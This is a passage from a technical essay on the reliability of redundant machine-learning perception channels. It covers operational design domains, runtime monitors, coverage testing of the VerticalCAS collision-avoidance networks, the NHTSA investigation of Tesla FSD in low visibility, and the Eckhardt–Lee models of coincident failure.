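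With a redundant pair of detectors, slowing down helps if both see a pedestrian late. Guo's Delft thesis, *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, trains a controller to keep the braking distance within the range at which the sensors can detect obstacles. Braking at 5 m/s², the shuttle needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 km/h and more than 12 metres from 40 km/h, before counting reaction time. If rain shortens both detectors' range to 10 metres, 40 km/h is therefore too fast. If both detectors miss the pedestrian completely, the lower speed makes the collision less severe but does not prevent it.

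The degree of membership also does not directly measure failure. A value of 0.5 describes the rain, and the detectors might work perfectly or badly at that intensity. Somebody still has to measure their performance there before choosing the speeds.

### How much runtime monitors catch

Two earlier proposals shaped the idea of checking the domain during operation. In 2018, Colwell, Phan and colleagues suggested that a vehicle should narrow its ODD when part of the vehicle fails. For example, a shuttle with a broken headlight might continue only in daylight. Torfah and colleagues then proposed the learned monitor in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*.

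Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the runway detector. An ODD monitor checks the stated conditions. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. A model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or its output for signs of an error.

The detector's training set contained 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and its validation set covered another five runways. The test images showed 79 runways that appeared in neither set.

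The out-of-distribution monitor was deliberately simple. It measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. For the model-scope monitor, the team recorded values from the end of the network whenever it correctly found a runway in training, then sorted these values into groups and drew a box around each. The monitor rejected any new detection whose values fell outside all the boxes.

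The published results give these rates:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Model-scope | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors did hardly better, but the model-scope monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would.

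Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images, but the error rate among those they accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitors do complement each other, as Dario and colleagues emphasise, since their individual gains nearly add up. However, three monitors that rejected images independently and at random would complement each other in much the same way. Dario and colleagues also conclude that monitors like these leave a system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

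The out-of-distribution monitor looks better on images the team deliberately degraded. With the strongest increase in brightness, it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. In the densest fog, it rejected about 95% of images, although the network was right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this rate of rejection acceptable because these conditions are rare in practice.

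Frosted blur, an effect like looking through frosted glass, was a more serious problem. At medium strength it nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%. The out-of-distribution monitor caught only 16% of the errors while rejecting 19% of the images, and the model-scope monitor caught 16% while rejecting 17%. Both did slightly worse than rejecting images at random. The ODD monitor could not help because the aircraft's position had not changed.

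These results come from one small network and fairly basic monitors, so better designs may do much better. They are still a reason not to assume that a system will detect the edge of its domain just because it has a monitor meant to do so.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a similar problem on public roads with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision and perceives the road only through cameras. Its degradation detection system is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

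NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

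Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company said that a new way of processing camera data had eliminated the glare problem. Nearly a year later, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this change or in which cars.

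In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million and notes that a recall typically follows this step. The investigation appears to have still been open in early December, though the evidence for this is thin. It consists of an AI-written article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), which treats the investigation as ongoing.

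NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, shows how hard the edge of a domain is to define. It describes reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain may not count, because the wipers can clear it. This definition avoids vague weather terms, but applying it requires knowing how well the system works in each condition.

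The letter therefore asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to alert the driver to those it can. Good answers would provide a measured edge for the domain.

Tesla developed the degradation detection system in 2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. NHTSA is seeking everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Without radar, glare can affect both FSD's view of the road and the information it uses to recognise that its view is poor. The human driver is in effect the second channel, and the same glare or fog may make it harder for them to see the danger in time.

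Nine crashes among millions of vehicles are not enough to estimate how often the warning system works. NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, and it believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the system is defective.

### Models with no natural boundary

Developers can list the streets and weather a shuttle will encounter, but a general-purpose model that answers questions on almost any subject has no obvious domain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that its risks are intractable to evaluate because it has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities don't certify a generic vehicle for every purpose, and Khlaaf sees no reason to start by attempting the equivalent for AI.

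Khlaaf proposes giving such models an ODD. Assessors describe each use by its application area, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or age), and the assets at stake. They then look for hazards that arise when these categories interact, and repeat the work for every intended use. In one example, a skin cancer classifier was trained on too few images of some groups, so it may miss cancer in a patient whose skin is not white.

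This is a useful way to find hazards, and a hospital that uses a model only to draft discharge letters could describe its domain fairly well. But the categories have no limits comparable to 7.6 mm of rain per hour. A user can move from a recipe to a question about drug doses in one message, and no instrument measures the change. Software could classify each message, but the classifier would probably be another learned component. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard to future research and rejects hardware methods based on random failure rates. Khlaaf therefore supports using the ODD to organise a risk assessment, but does not suggest that it makes redundant models fail independently.

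The later SecODD proposal for network defence software is narrower and lists authorised actions. Ordinary software can enforce this edge by blocking any action that isn't on the list, which is much easier than deciding whether a conversation has become medical. However, two models could still make the same bad choice among the permitted actions.

### One monitor for every channel

An ODD monitor checks conditions such as rain or the aircraft's position. These are the same whichever network processes the images, so engineers have good reason to install one monitor for all channels. The monitor usually applies fixed rules, so it is easier to verify than a network. It can also prevent joint failures that comparing the networks would never reveal.

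The same arrangement makes the monitor a common cause of failure. If its rain gauge sticks at 2 mm per hour, both detectors stay in service in a downpour that neither can handle, which makes a joint failure more likely. A shared monitor therefore belongs in the analysis as a separate source of failure, as does the hydraulic unit behind the shutdown valves.

False alarms also affect every channel. The shuttle can usually stop safely, but a pilot may need the landing aid when the monitor switches it off. A nuclear plant could not accept a monitor that disconnected both temperature sensors when the room filled with steam.

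Separate monitors would reduce this risk if they failed on different occasions. Suppose each network has its own model-scope monitor, which wrongly rejects 8% of correct results. If the false alarms are independent, both channels drop out together on about 0.6% of images, compared with 8% if the monitors always react alike. The rate for real monitors is probably in between, since they respond to the same scene.

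Monitors that use different methods may not fail independently either. Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution monitor examined the image and their model-scope monitor examined the network, but both performed poorly on frosted blur. Engineers who rely on two monitors should test both on the same degraded images and count how often they miss the same error.

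## Whether passing tests vouches for conditions not tested

Even if a perfect monitor kept the city shuttle inside its ODD, the shuttle's developers could not test both pedestrian detectors in every permitted combination of rain, light, traffic and clothing. They have to infer how the detectors will perform in conditions they never tried. Nuclear engineers make a similar inference when they test one aged sensor in a steam chamber, and their inference is usually sound because of how steam damages equipment.

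### Why one harsh test can cover milder conditions

Engineers know which stresses a pipe break produces and roughly what each does to a sensor. More heat or radiation generally does more damage, so a sensor that survives an hour at 170 °C should also survive an hour at 150 °C, even if nobody tested it at that temperature.

This also works for several stresses at once. If raising any of them never reduces the damage, the damage is greatest when they are all at their maximum. A sensor that passes a test under those conditions should pass everywhere else in the range, so one test is enough however many stresses there are. The margins in IEEE 323 set the test slightly beyond those maximums.

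The rule does not hold for some hardware. Oxygen takes time to diffuse into cable insulation, so a short, intense dose of radiation can do less harm than the same dose spread over decades. Ferry, Carpentier and Cornaton (2021), in *Radio-Oxidation Ageing of XLPE Containing Different Additives and Filler*, irradiated insulation at two dose rates and called for ageing studies in conditions as close as possible to those in a plant. Stresses such as heat and radiation can also interact, but engineers can deal with such an interaction once they know about it. *Penetration Routes of Oxygen and Moisture into the Insulation of FR-EPDM Cables* compared a cable that had spent 29 years in a nuclear plant with a similar one aged by heat and gamma rays together, and found the method for choosing the combined treatment suitable.

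A standard test of immunity to electromagnetic interference exposes equipment to radio waves whose strength rises and falls 1,000 times a second. *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?* (Armstrong and Pissoort, 2019) describes two cases in which equipment passed such tests at up to 100 volts per metre but could withstand no more than 0.01 volts per metre when the waves pulsed at the circuit's own operating frequency. Engineers discovered both problems by accident. Using stronger waves in the standard test would not have revealed them, because the failures depended on how fast the waves pulsed.

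Armstrong and Pissoort argue that engineers can extrapolate from tested to untested states in linear electronics but not in digital systems. Their example, a modest digital device with 48 bits of input, has about 280 trillion possible inputs. Testing each for 100 nanoseconds would take 326 days, and engineers would have to repeat the tests at every radio frequency. So nuclear plants can't rely on worst-case testing for all their hardware either, although it works well for heat and steam.

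### Worse results in easier conditions

Some conditions affect a learned component much as heat affects a sensor. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. Their 972 scenes combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Denser fog consistently lowered the confidence of YOLOv8, one of the five detectors they used, at every degree of obstruction. If fog were the only condition that mattered, a pass in the densest fog would be good evidence that the detector would also pass in lighter fog.

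The car needed 25.55 metres to stop, and the researchers required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 by that distance. In one of the harshest scenes, with full cloud, the heaviest rain, substantial fog, a low sun and a tree partly covering the sign, the average was about 0.70. In clear weather with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, it was close to zero. Because the obstructions differed, these results do not show that rain helps, but they do show that a near-pass in terrible weather is weak evidence of how the detectors will perform on a clear day.

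Moving closer to the sign did not always raise the detectors' confidence either. On a rainy night, average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres from the partly hidden sign, then fell to 0.55 three metres closer. In clear weather, with a sign whose colour and texture the researchers had altered, it dropped from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached. The detectors also disagreed less at that point, so a second detector might have given little protection.

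Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, give fuller results from the IIHS track tests. These are the Mazda's average speed reductions on low beams:

| Dummy's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

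The Mazda slowed somewhat for black clothing on an unlit road, which a tester might reasonably treat as the worst case, but it did not slow at all for the strips, which make a person easier for a human driver to see. The jacket helped on the unlit road but was worse than plain black at 20 lux. Each condition had only a few runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the complete lack of response to the strips is harder to explain that way.

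The Honda did not slow for the jacket in any run. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that high-visibility clothing also had mixed effects in the motoring organisation AAA's 2025 night tests, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Kidd and Spivey suggest that standardised test dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly. If so, the dummy is a coupling factor, because two manufacturers that tune their systems to the same dummy may miss the same real people.

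Even when performance falls consistently as conditions worsen, tests at the two extremes may not show where it becomes unacceptable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured the share of drones a detector found as researchers thickened the fog in its images. The share fell from 92% in clear air to 38% at the second fog level, and most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. Developers who tested only clear air and heavy fog and interpolated linearly between the results would greatly overestimate the detector's performance in light fog.

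Preparing for the worst case may not help much in milder conditions either. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) found that detectors trained on light or moderate fog sometimes matched or beat detectors trained only on very heavy fog.

As with the shuttle's wet nights, developers cannot tell from separate limits for fog and rain which mixtures a detector can handle. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) therefore varies weather and lighting together while keeping the scenes fixed, and maps the conditions in which each detector meets the same requirement. Developers of a redundant pair would need both detectors' maps, because the pair is most vulnerable in conditions where both fall short.

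### The number of combinations

If passing tests at the corners does not show that a system would pass in the interior, developers can divide each parameter into levels and test every combination. Ten parameters with five levels each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, often called cells. At one test a minute, testing each cell once would take more than 18 years. An eleventh parameter with five levels would multiply the number of tests by five.

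A less demanding goal is to cover every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with darkness, at least once. The 45 pairs of parameters each have 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so 25 tests is the theoretical minimum, and a practical plan needs somewhat more. But a failure that requires rain, darkness and a parked ambulance together could easily go undetected.

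### Covering the domain of VerticalCAS

EASA's guidance asks for coverage of the whole ODD without saying exactly how to demonstrate it. Stefani and colleagues propose a method and try it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, introduced the system. The coverage study divides its five inputs like this:

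| Input | Range | Intervals | Intervals used in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The method has five steps:

1. **Grouping** merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. With only five inputs, the study skipped this step.
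2. **Dependency analysis** separates relationships that follow from physics from those that engineers must estimate from data. In this case, physics settles the important ones.
3. **Constraints** remove combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. **Discretisation** divides each remaining range into intervals, which should be narrower where small differences matter more for safety. The study assumed equal criticality throughout each range, so its intervals have equal widths.
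5. **Coverage testing** checks which cells contain at least one scenario and lists the rest.

The main constraint compares the altitude gap with the time left. The other aircraft flies level in these scenarios, and the aircraft with VerticalCAS can change height by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A near mid-air collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest relevant gap in feet is therefore

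h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

With ten seconds left, that is about 633 feet. An aircraft 1,000 feet above or below cannot get close enough in time, so testers can skip that cell. A second constraint removes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The five inputs together make 55,296,000 cells. Treating the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as single intervals leaves 192,000, and the two constraints cut these to 76,416. Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million records from earlier simulations. The records covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.6%, because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The script lists the missing combinations, and engineers can turn these into new scenarios and repeat the check until no combinations are missing.

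That list is the most useful result, because without a grid nobody would have known how much was missing from even almost two million records.

The 60% reduction is less convincing evidence that nothing important is missing. Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but an encounter in which the aircraft are moving apart is harmless only if the system does not make them converge. If the other aircraft is 200 feet above and the pilot is descending slowly, a mistaken order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute could bring the two together in seconds.

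Ignoring the previous advice is a bigger problem. The study ignores it because this input keeps successive advice consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. But Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine separate networks, one for each kind of previous advice, so a scenario in a given cell tests only one of the nine there.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) used mathematical proof to examine eight VerticalCAS networks over the full range of inputs for another aircraft in level flight. The two networks used after a "do not climb" or "do not descend" advisory were safe. The other six were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of dangerous inputs. In one example, the system told the pilot to climb, then ordered a descent that led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

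Tests of these networks that always used "do not climb" as the previous advice could in principle cover all 76,416 cells without finding any of these failures. When Teuber and colleagues also let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found dangerous inputs for the two safe networks as well. Both inputs that the coverage study reduced to single intervals can therefore determine whether the advice is safe.

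### What a covered cell proves

Covering a cell shows only that at least one scenario fell within it. Stefani and colleagues say that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety, because it does not show that the model behaves correctly there. Even a correct response shows this at only one point in a cell that spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second. The grid also has no axis for a parameter that the developers left out. Such omissions produce what *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* calls novelty data.

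A complete check is possible for VerticalCAS because its networks only compress an existing table of correct answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) checked each of nine networks at all 4,053,465 points in its part of the table. On average, the networks gave the right advice at 97.77% of the points. A "safety net" stores the correct advice for the rest, roughly 800,000 points across the nine networks, and overrides the network there.

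The combined system matches the table at every point, so two redundant channels built this way could not both deviate from the table at any of those points. However, an error in the table would affect both channels. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest point, and the guarantee does not cover conditions between points.

Nobody has a table of correct answers for every image a pedestrian detector might receive, and proving such a detector correct is also infeasible for now. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 simple computing units, far fewer than a modern image detector has.

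### Counting failures in a representative sample

Developers can instead draw test cases at random from the shuttle's expected operation and count how often both detectors fail. If the probability of a joint failure is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

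The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To support a joint failure rate of at most one in a million, the developers need about three million tests without a joint failure. If one occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 million tests.

These figures do not depend on the number of parameters. Three million random tests are fewer than the 9,765,625 needed to cover the ten-parameter grid once. The random tests can also reveal failures caused by conditions nobody thought to list.

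Three million tests is still a minimum. If the true rate is one in two million, which meets the target, a run of three million tests has only a 22% chance of producing no joint failures. Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31.5 million tests for the same target because it also limits the risk of rejecting a good system.

Testing each detector separately takes far fewer tests but provides no evidence that the detectors fail independently. About 3,000 tests without a miss would support a miss rate of one in 1,000 for each. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a million only if the failures are independent.

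The bound also describes average operation. If a dangerous condition affects one pedestrian in ten million, three million tests have only about a 26% chance of including it. Consecutive frames of the same pedestrian do not count as separate tests, and neither do Pai's 12 images of one sign.

A sensible plan would use random tests to estimate the joint failure rate and a grid to add tests of rare combinations of conditions that the random sample is likely to miss. The developers should leave the added tests out of the estimate or weight them by how often those conditions occur.

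### Retraining

Evidence for a sensor expires with age, and that for a network when its developers retrain it, perhaps every few months, because the retrained network is a new item.

A replacement sensor from the same production line should be nearly identical to the one that passed the test, and margins cover the small differences. Retrained networks can differ more. Christensen and colleagues trained each VerticalCAS design five times on the same data, and the share of wrong answers varied from run to run. The variation grew substantially when they used more than 50 to 100 units per layer. If training on the same data can change which inputs a network gets wrong, so can training on new data.

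An update can also improve one part of a system and make another result worse. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) compared three versions of a drone landing system. The second had 31% fewer collisions than the first but slightly more failures during landing. Its developers attributed the increase to a new learned detector for the landing marker, although it was much better at finding markers than the old software. Another explanation is that more drones survived long enough to attempt a landing. Either way, the improvement in marker detection did not predict the system's landing performance.

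For redundant detectors, the overlap between their errors also matters. Suppose two detectors each miss 1,000 pedestrians in a million, including 50 that both miss. After retraining, one detector misses only 800, but 100 of those are also missed by the other. Joint failures have doubled even though the retrained detector has improved, and developers would see this only if they tested the pair again.

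Rerunning recorded images through a new network is much cheaper than ageing and steaming another sensor. But if developers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same three million images, those images are no longer an independent test and the 3/n bound no longer applies. The developers need fresh images for the final check.

Regulators differ in how they handle such changes. The US nuclear rule generally covers replacements as well. EASA allows only frozen models, which implies that a retrained model needs new evidence. Control over cars already on US roads appears looser, since NHTSA was uncertain which Teslas had the new camera processing.

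The timing of updates can be a coupling factor. If the shuttle's operator installs new versions of both detectors on the same night, and both teams trained on a new batch of images with the same labelling mistake, both channels acquire the fault at once. If the operator instead updated one detector and waited until the new pair had built up a record before updating the other, a detector without that mistake would stay in service in the meantime.

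## How limiting the domain changes the probability of joint failure

Two teams that share no images or code may still train pedestrian detectors that miss the same people, because some people are harder to detect than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the size of this effect for computer programs. Their model can also be used to calculate what developers gain by excluding difficult conditions from an ODD.

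Two coins flipped under the same condition can represent two components, with tails as failure. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. The chance that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.26, which is slightly more than the 0.25 that independence predicts, entirely because the coins share a condition.

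### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Imagine repeating a development process many times, collecting new street images and training a new network each time. The difficulty function θ(x) is the fraction of these networks that would fail on input x. If P(x) is the probability that x occurs, a single network fails with probability

E[θ] = Σ θ(x) P(x)

Now take two networks from this process, developed independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

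E[θ²] = Σ θ(x)² P(x) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. A variance is never negative, so on average such a pair fails together at least as often as it would if failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for every input that can occur.

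Programs can fail together more often than independence predicts even when each input causes few of them to fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would be expected to fail less than once in a billion inputs, but under their model it takes 17 programs to achieve that rate.

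Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) explains that the same mathematics applies to hardware if the level of stress replaces the input. Temperature sensors that often fail in steam have a very uneven difficulty function, and qualification makes it nearly flat. Limiting an ODD, by contrast, removes some inputs without changing any θ(x).

### Fog and low sun

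Suppose the shuttle's two detectors face three conditions:

| Condition | Share of inputs | θ | Misses by one network, per million inputs | Misses by both, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.001 | 980 | 1 |
| Low sun | 1% | 0.3 | 3,000 | 900 |
| Dense fog | 1% | 0.8 | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| Total | 100% | | 11,980 | 7,301 |

The joint failure rate is 0.0073, about 51 times what it would be if the networks failed independently. If the first network misses a pedestrian, the second has a 61% chance of missing it too. This percentage is the counterpart of the beta factor, but it changes with the mix of inputs.

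If the ODD excludes dense fog and a perfect monitor enforces the limit, the joint failure rate on the remaining inputs falls by a factor of eight, to 0.00091. A single network's failure rate falls only by a factor of three, from 0.012 to 0.0040. The chance that the second network fails when the first has failed drops to 23%. The limit is therefore well worth having, although the two networks still fail together about 56 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

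How much limiting the domain reduces joint failure depends on how much fog the monitor detects. If it misses 5% of the fog, the probability of joint failure rises to 0.00123, and about a quarter of joint failures happen in the missed fog, which makes up only 0.05% of the inputs. If it misses half the fog, the probability is 0.0041 and most of the reduction is lost.

With fog excluded, low sun accounts for 99.9% of the joint failures. Cutting both networks' failure rates in ordinary conditions tenfold would reduce a single network's total failures by about a fifth and leave joint failures almost unchanged. Halving θ in low sun would cut joint failures by three-quarters, because the pair's failure rate there is proportional to θ². A team that looks only at each network's average accuracy could easily focus on ordinary images, when improving performance in low sun would prevent far more joint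 failures.

The developers might also exclude low sun. If θ is 0.001 for every ordinary input, the networks then fail independently and miss the same person once in a million. But suppose 0.1% of the pedestrians in ordinary conditions wear reflective strips that give them a θ of 0.9, and everyone else has a θ of 0.0001. The average is still 0.001, so tests that report one miss rate for ordinary conditions would look the same, but the joint failure rate would be about 810 in a million.

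A boundary excludes the difficult regions outside it but doesn't reduce the variation in difficulty inside it. The eightfold gain also requires the boundary to separate hard inputs from easy ones, and in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment even an exact boundary hardly did so.

### How even the difficulty has to be

A verified ODD would do the full work of qualification only if difficulty were nearly constant inside it. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, make it possible to put a number on "nearly". If k is the highest value of θ in the domain divided by the lowest, then

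E[θ²] ≤ (E[θ])² × (k + 1)² / 4k

For several values of k, this gives:

| Highest θ divided by lowest θ | Joint failure rate, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 times the independent rate |
| 10 | 3 times |
| 100 | 26 times |
| 300 | 76 times |

The requirement is less strict than it sounds, because a tenfold variation in difficulty makes joint failure at most three times as likely as independence predicts. Bishop and Strigini also give a real example. For about 3,000 people's first attempts at a simple programming problem, the difficulty θ ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, so two such programs would fail together at most 17% more often than independence predicts.

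Pedestrian detectors are unlikely to do as well. The last row of the table matches the shuttle with fog excluded, where θ ranges from 0.001 to 0.3. The true range is probably far wider, because almost any competent network will find a person alone in a sunlit street. Excellent performance on easy images lowers the smallest θ and raises k, which weakens this guarantee.

If the lowest difficulty is unknown or zero, a simpler limit still holds:

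E[θ²] ≤ θ_max × E[θ]

Here θ_max is the difficulty of the hardest input in the domain. With fog excluded, the limit is 0.3 × 0.0040, or 0.0012, which is not far above the true rate of 0.00091. But if any fog gets past the monitor, θ_max returns to 0.8. At a 5% miss rate, the limit is 0.0035, nearly three times the true rate for that case. To use this formula, developers need evidence about the hardest input the shuttle can meet, however rare, which average test results do not provide.

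The probability of joint failure also depends on the mix of inputs. If the operator moves the shuttle to a street that runs east to west and the share of inputs with low sun increases to 5%, the probability of joint failure rises to 0.0045, about five times the previous rate, although the networks and the ODD have not changed.

### Giving the channels different weaknesses

The model so far assumes that both networks come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow two different processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

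E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Covariance replaces variance, and it can be negative. If inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the shuttle's second network reads a thermal camera. Low sun doesn't bother it, but on hot afternoons people are about as warm as the street behind them and it misses 30% of them. With fog excluded and the two difficult conditions each making up 1% of inputs, the difficulties might be:

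| Condition | Ordinary camera | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (98%) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Low sun (1%) | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Hot afternoon (1%) | 0.001 | 0.3 |

Each network misses about 4,000 pedestrians in a million. If their misses were independent, the two networks would jointly miss 16, but the formula gives seven. Two networks that both used the ordinary camera would jointly miss about 900.

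Developers should not count on a negative covariance, though. Littlewood and colleagues reported that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in one programming experiment and a negative one in another, in which researchers had planted the errors. They considered the second case contrived and knew of no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

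Limiting the domain can also change which pair is best. Imagine a network B that is better than A in fog, with a θ of 0.3, but misses 80% of pedestrians in low sun. Over the three original conditions, A and B have the same average failure rate, and a pair made of one A and one B fails together less often than two As, at 0.0048 against 0.0073. Once the ODD excludes fog, the mixed pair's rate is 0.0024, against 0.00091 for two As, because B's only advantage was in fog. Teams should therefore settle the domain before choosing how to diversify their channels, and look for differences that matter inside it.

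The two channels fail independently even if only one of them has constant difficulty. If θ_B always equals c, then E[θ_A θ_B] = c × E[θ_A], however much A's difficulty varies. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) uses this result in a study based on a nuclear reactor's protection system. For the shuttle, it means that the developers need to make only one channel equally reliable everywhere in the ODD, and that channel need not be a learned component.

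### Dividing the domain into subdomains

If developers cannot make the ODD equally difficult throughout, they can divide it into subdomains and measure the channels' failure rates in each. Let Sᵢ be a subdomain, such as low sun, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two channels' failure rates there. If the subdomains cover the whole ODD without overlapping, the overall joint failure rate is the sum of the subdomains' joint failure rates, each weighted by how often that subdomain occurs.

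Two channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails alone, so

P(both fail) ≤ Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) P(Sᵢ)

This limit holds whether or not the networks fail independently. For the pair with the thermal camera, tests of the whole domain would show only that the probability of joint failure is at most about 0.0040, the failure rate of each network. Measuring the three conditions separately lowers the limit to 0.001, because in every condition at least one network misses only one person in 1,000. If two networks share the same weaknesses, measuring the conditions separately does not lower the limit.

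Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003) developed this approach for specific pairs of programs in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*. They found that the bounds depend strongly on how the programs' failure rates vary between subdomains and on how fine-grained the data on that variation are. In some cases developers can demonstrate a bound very close to the true failure rate before the system goes into service.

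To get the rates and weights right, developers need test images that represent the low sun the shuttle will meet, and they need to know how often it occurs.

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates in each subdomain and adding up the weighted results gives a much lower estimate, seven in a million for the thermal pair. This is correct if the channels fail independently within every subdomain, for instance because they were developed independently and difficulty within each subdomain is constant for at least one of them. If 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions belong to an unidentified group that each network misses nine times out of ten, as with the reflective strips, the true figure is about 800 in a million. That is below the limit of 1,000 in a million but more than 100 times the product estimate.

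Littlewood and colleagues expect independence inside a subdomain only in special cases, such as hardware under constant stress. Similar inputs usually cause similar problems for both sets of developers. They therefore suggest that a regulator treat the product estimate as the best figure a developer could claim, and that the true rate is probably higher.

The reactor that Bishop and colleagues studied was closer to the special case. It had fewer than 20 types of demand, and engineers had estimated how often the hardware would fail on each. Every demand of a given type needed the same equipment to work, so a constant failure rate within a type was plausible. One of the two channels also contained software, for which they could estimate only an overall failure rate.

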